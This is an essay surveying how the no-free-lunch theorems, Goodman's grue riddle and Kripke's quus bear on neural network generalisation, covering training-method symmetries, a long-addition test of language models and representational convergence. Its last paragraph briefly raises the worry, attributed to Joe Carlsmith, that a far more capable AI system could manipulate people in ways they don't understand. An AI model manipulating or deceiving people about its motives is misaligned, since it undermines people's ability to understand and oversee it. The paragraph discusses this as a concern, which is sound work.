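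Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give an example about predicting the future. On each of three days, a bowl of oatmeal is either tasty or not, which makes eight possible histories. There are 128 ways of predicting each day from the days before. Each of them makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in another three, and three errors in the last.

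These averages matter only if all the labellings are equally likely. In that case the label of each new item is an independent coin toss, and nobody could learn anything from examples. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert needs to justify this assumption, and that critics who try to show that the world is regular have taken on a burden of proof that was his. A weaker result still holds without the assumption. Any method that uses only data does badly in some situation where another method does well. The learner that goes by colour, for example, does badly when the true rule is shape.

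They reply that most standard methods need a second input besides the data, a set of rules to choose from, which they call a model. Given enough examples, the rule with the fewest training errors performs nearly as well as the best rule in a suitable set, while the rule with the most errors does not. This justifies the method relative to the set, but *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) states that there is no absolute justification for any such set. The reply also helps less with neural networks than with simpler methods. A wide network can express almost any labelling, so its set of possible rules excludes very little, and most of the selection happens during training.

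Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, answer the theorem by arguing that data from real problems is highly compressible, meaning that a short program can reproduce it. Random data almost never is, since in any programming language at most one string of bits in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself. The researchers used trained networks to compress the labels of real data sets to well below the size random labels would need. They also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images. Convolutional networks designed for photographs learned these images well enough for the researchers to prove limits on the networks' error. Even language models with random weights favoured simple continuations of number sequences. If this is right, a learner only has to suit the problems that occur in practice,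 and many of those share a structure that networks favour.

This helps explain why learning is possible at all, but it doesn't decide between the colour and shape rules, which are about equally short. Goldblum and colleagues also measure complexity in one fixed programming language. Scorzato, in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, shows that simplicity rules out little if we can choose any language. Anyone can write any theory as Ξ = 0 by putting all its laws into the definition of Ξ. His remedy is to require that a theory's basic quantities be directly measurable, each with a single value and a margin of error. A network's inputs, such as pixel brightness, are usually measured quantities too, so whoever decides what to measure and how to code it has already restricted the language.

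### Goodman's riddle as a theorem

Lauc (2018), in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, argues that the no-free-lunch theorems formalise Goodman's riddle. Machine learning researchers often describe them instead as a formal version of David Hume's problem of how past experience can justify any expectation about the future. The difficulty in the theorem is that the examples support too many conclusions. For every rule that a learner extends correctly, the proof constructs a counterpart that agrees on the training examples and reverses the labels of the new ones, much as "grue" agrees with "green" on the emeralds examined so far. The learner's gain on one rule therefore equals its loss on the other. Lauc restates the riddle in similar terms, as the claim that no inductive strategy predicts better than chance on average over all possible languages.

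Lauc (2020), in *Machine Learning and the Philosophical Problems of Induction*, adds that Goodman's and Quine's doubts about similarity bear on unsupervised learning, where a program learns from unlabelled examples. A program that groups these examples by similarity has no correct answers from which to learn which similarities matter.

The theorem and the riddle share a construction, but the theorem gives green and grue equal weight and averages over them, whereas Goodman assumed they are not on a par and asked what the difference is. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accordingly connect the riddle with the problem of describing which inferences count as inductive. That problem does not arise for the theorem, which covers every possible method. The theorem's gains and losses cancel only if the set of possible rules has a particular symmetry, and Lauc notes that only a tiny fraction of sets have it.

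### What a training procedure fixes

Goodman's argument depends on a change of vocabulary. The two-weight model shows how describing the same items differently affects a network. With colour and shape both coded as ±1, weights starting at zero and targets of 1 and −1, the red circle scores 0, which is a tie.

If we replace shape with matching, which is +1 for red squares and blue circles and −1 for the other two items, the red square becomes (1, 1), the blue circle (−1, 1) and the red circle (1, −1). Matching has the same value in both training examples, so it can't separate them. The model ends with a weight of 1 on colour and 0 on matching, so the red circle scores 1, which means A. If the inputs are shape and matching, the red circle scores −1, which means B. Counting shared predicates gave the same three answers.

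So Goodman's argument applies to the coding of the inputs, because whoever chooses the coding helps to choose the respects of similarity. But some changes of coding don't affect how the model generalises. For example, using (colour + shape)/√2 and (shape − colour)/√2 as the two inputs rotates all the points by 45 degrees on a graph with colour and shape as its axes. The red circle still scores 0, because this model's kernel is the dot product of two inputs, and rotation leaves every dot product unchanged.

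Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, prove that rotating all the training and test inputs in the same way doesn't change the probabilities of a fully connected network's predictions, whatever the network's depth. The proof requires the first layer's starting weights to be equally likely to point in any direction, as they are when each is drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero. Andrew Ng showed in 2004 that learners with this symmetry can need far more examples than a method that favours using few input features.

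Li and colleagues describe a task that shows the disadvantage. Each input is a list of, say, 100 numbers, all zero except for one that is +1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that number. Fifty training examples cover at most half of the positions. If a new input has its non-zero number in a position not covered by training, its dot product with every training input is zero, whether that number is +1 or −1, so the network does no better than chance. A convolutional network that applies one filter at every position and adds up the results could learn the task from a single example.

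In a harder task, the network must determine whether the first half of the inputs has a larger sum of squares than the second half. Li and colleagues prove that the number of examples a fully connected network needs grows with the square of the number of inputs, while a fixed number is enough for a convolutional network. A wide fully connected network could represent the convolutional network's solution, but this kind of training doesn't find it without many more examples.

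Different training methods ignore different changes of description. Li and colleagues list several for fully connected networks, with suitable starting weights:

| Training method | Changes to the inputs that make no difference |
|---|---|
| Newton's method, starting from zero | any reversible linear change, including rescaling |
| plain gradient descent | rotations and reflections |
| Adam | reordering the inputs or reversing their signs |

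In the earlier example, with colour coded as ±2 and shape as ±1, the red circle scored 0.6 with gradient descent and 0.33 with Adam. If we rotate the axes so that the red square and blue circle both lie along one of them, both methods give 0.6. Adam adjusts each weight separately, so its result depends on which properties the coding represents as separate numbers.

A network that is symmetric under rotation can therefore still be far from neutral. Doubling the numbers that encode colour is not a rotation, and it can change the result of gradient descent. Even a plain fully connected network has a definite measure of similarity, which depends on the lengths of the input vectors and the angles between them.

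Favouring the given inputs over mixtures of them helps when only a few inputs matter. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies a task where the probability of each label depends on only *s* of the *d* inputs. With *n* examples, any method with rotation symmetry has an avoidable loss at least proportional to (*d* − 1)/*n*. Writing each weight as a product of two, as in the earlier two-layer model, breaks the symmetry and reduces the avoidable loss to the order of *s* log *d*/*n*. If three of 1,000 inputs matter, the first bound is 999/*n* and the second is about 21/*n*, ignoring constants.

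According to *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024), this happens because a symmetric method must do equally well on every rotated version of a problem, so it can't do especially well on any of them. The advantage of breaking the symmetry depends on having the right inputs, and it would disappear if the label depended on a mixture of all 1,000. The symmetric method could also recover the right weights if the examples gave the exact probability of each label and there were more examples than inputs.

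### Quality spaces and entrenchment

Quine argued that a child must find some things more alike than others before the first lesson. An untrained network also has such a standard of similarity, given by its kernel. The parallel is close for an infinitely wide network, whose kernel never changes, but training soon alters the standard in ordinary networks. The standard also depends on more than the architecture, because the coding of the inputs, the optimiser and the starting weights all contribute. McCoy and colleagues' BERT models, for example, generalised differently although only their random seeds differed. People's inborn standards must vary less than this, or children could hardly learn the same word from the same few examples.

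Engineers keep the architectures that do well on tests, much as Quine thought natural selection had shaped our own standard of similarity. Both kinds of selection can favour only what has worked so far. Engineers will keep a network that classifies images by texture as long as texture works on the test photographs.

Pretraining resembles Goodman's entrenchment, because it gives the model a long record of using some features to make predictions. The model trained on archaic bird names, for example, seems to have generalised from them using a pattern it had already learned in pretraining. But entrenchment depends on how often people have projected a predicate, whereas generalisation in Li and Webb's networks also depended on the variety of the training data.

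The parallel also fails because Goodman used entrenchment to explain which inferences are legitimate. He expected people to revise a rule when it led to inferences they couldn't accept. Gradient descent includes no such step, and pretraining can strengthen a misleading feature as readily as a useful one.

More generally, what causes a model to generalise in one way doesn't justify its doing so. Someone could in principle trace every step by which the metal token in the hospital X-rays came to influence the pneumonia detector, and this would explain the model's predictions without giving any reason to trust them. It would, however, show that relying on them means assuming that each hospital's pneumonia rate will stay roughly the same and that new scans will come from the same hospitals. A doctor could check these assumptions, but only by making further ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept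 that this regress may have no end, but they point out that actual enquiry works with such local assumptions, not with a general principle that nature is uniform.

### Adding longer numbers

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, turned Kripke's example of addition into a test. They fine-tuned language models to add numbers up to a certain length, then gave them slightly longer ones. They counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. Some models received the sums as plain text. Others also received a numerical code for each number, or a marker for each digit's place, so that units lined up with units and tens with tens.

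| Model | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy at trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M, plain text | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B, plain text | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, plain text | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, numerical codes | 20 digits | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, place markers | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

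Barman and colleagues take the sudden drop as evidence that the models learned regularities tied to the trained lengths instead of the rule for addition. Occasional errors can't explain the drop, because if every digit of the plain Qwen model's answers had the same independent chance of being wrong, its accuracy on 22-digit numbers should still have been above 50 per cent.

But adding longer numbers requires both keeping track of the digits and knowing how to add them, and Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't fully separate these abilities. The place markers helped considerably even though they contain no procedure for carrying, which suggests that lining up the digits was part of the difficulty. A network could therefore fail at longer sums because it loses track of the digits, even if it has learned how to add.

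If a model fails, Kripke's own argument doesn't support the conclusion that it has no rule. He stressed that people make mistakes and can't take in very long numbers. Success wouldn't prove that a model had the rule either, as Barman and colleagues accept. If a model added every pair of 1,000-digit numbers correctly, its answers would still fit a version of quus that differs from addition only for longer numbers. The test does measure how far a model's ability extends.

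A model's weights fix its output for every input, but they don't settle which function it computes, because they don't determine which outputs are mistakes. As Kripke pointed out, whether a calculating machine is adding badly or computing some other function correctly depends on what its designer intended.

A model's intermediate steps provide evidence that its answers alone do not. Barman and colleagues also gave models an explicit rule for adding digit by digit and asked them to write out every step. On five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right, but only 24 of those 90 had every step correct. The model must often have reached the answer in some other way, though it may still have been adding. Gradient descent can sometimes find general rules, despite the failures on longer numbers. Courtois and colleagues' small networks for filling in outlines learned a rule that worked on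 rows with twice as many outline pixels as those in training.

### Do networks converge on real kinds?

If the world determines which respects of similarity are the right ones, as Lewis thought, networks trained in different ways might all learn them. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed something like this in 2024. Their *Platonic representation hypothesis* is that networks are converging on a shared representation of the reality behind their data, even when some are trained on images and others on text.

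*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews the evidence for convergence. A common method is to measure the similarity between each pair of items in one network's embeddings and compare the results with those from another network. In one experiment the paper describes, researchers matched ten categories of image with their names using only the similarities within each network, without any paired examples, and got up to 100 per cent right. A method designed for larger problems correctly labelled 51.1 per cent of a standard set of photographs, where guessing would give 10 per cent. Other results are much weaker. The similarities in two language models had average correlations of less than 0.1 with those in recordings of brain activity.

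Ramidi and Scharp accept that a shared structure exists but reject the Platonic explanation. The structure might come from the methods that produce embeddings, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions particular to human life on Earth. People took the photographs and wrote the text that networks are trained on, so both reflect what people notice and care about. Networks could agree for that reason without having found divisions that exist independently of us.

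Agreement of this kind also doesn't determine how the red circle is labelled. Some of the evidence comes from finding a linear map that turns one network's embeddings into another's, and such a map may stretch some directions and shrink others. Suppose one network codes colour as ±2 and shape as ±1, and another codes colour as ±1 and shape as ±2. A linear map converts one code into the other exactly, but the two-weight model labels the red circle A if trained on the first code and B if trained on the second. Two networks can therefore represent the same features and still generalise along different ones.

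Networks may also rely on features that people can't perceive. Changes to a photograph that are too small for a person to notice can make a network classify a dog as a cat. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered many photographs in this way, labelled each with the category the network now assigned to it, and trained a new network on the results. Most of the labels looked wrong to a person, but the new network classified unaltered photographs far better than chance, so the invisible changes must have contained features that really help to predict the category.

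The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) that this result reopens Goodman's problem. These features support successful predictions about new photographs, although no human language has words for them. Buckner suggested that some may be real properties of cats and dogs that are available only to a different kind of perceiver, while others may be artefacts of the way networks process images. Artefacts can also be useful, as when lens flare in a photograph shows roughly where the sun was, even though the flare wasn't part of the scene. Buckner thought that researchers need a theory of such artefacts before they can tell them from real properties.

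His argument makes convergence weaker evidence for real kinds, since networks with similar designs could converge on the same artefact. A feature would be a better candidate for a real kind if it stayed predictive when the cameras, the architecture and the source of the data all changed. Agreement between image and text networks is some evidence of this sort, because their inputs are so different, but it can't rule out a common human source, as Ramidi and Scharp object.

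### When the right answer is itself unsettled

The red circle has a correct label once somebody says whether the blocks are for a board with shaped holes or a display of paints. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, doubts that there is always a correct way to extend an ethical concept to a new case. One of his examples is whether using pigs in medical experiments is acceptable. People with different values may disagree, but so may people who start with the same values and develop them differently. He thinks it plausible that no way of developing them is objectively correct. People may still care which way an AI system develops them, because one of the ways is their own, even if they can't describe it. A conflict test could show how a model extends the concept to such a case, but there might be no agreed answer to compare the result with.

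Carlsmith thinks a model with a slightly different concept of honesty could still be honest in all the cases that matter, so he doesn't conclude that a model's concepts must match human ones exactly. It takes no subtle philosophy to see that a model shouldn't lie about its motives or try to kill people. He worries more about manipulation, because a system far more capable than people could influence them in ways they don't understand. People would then have to rely on the system to extend the concept of manipulation to those cases as they would want.
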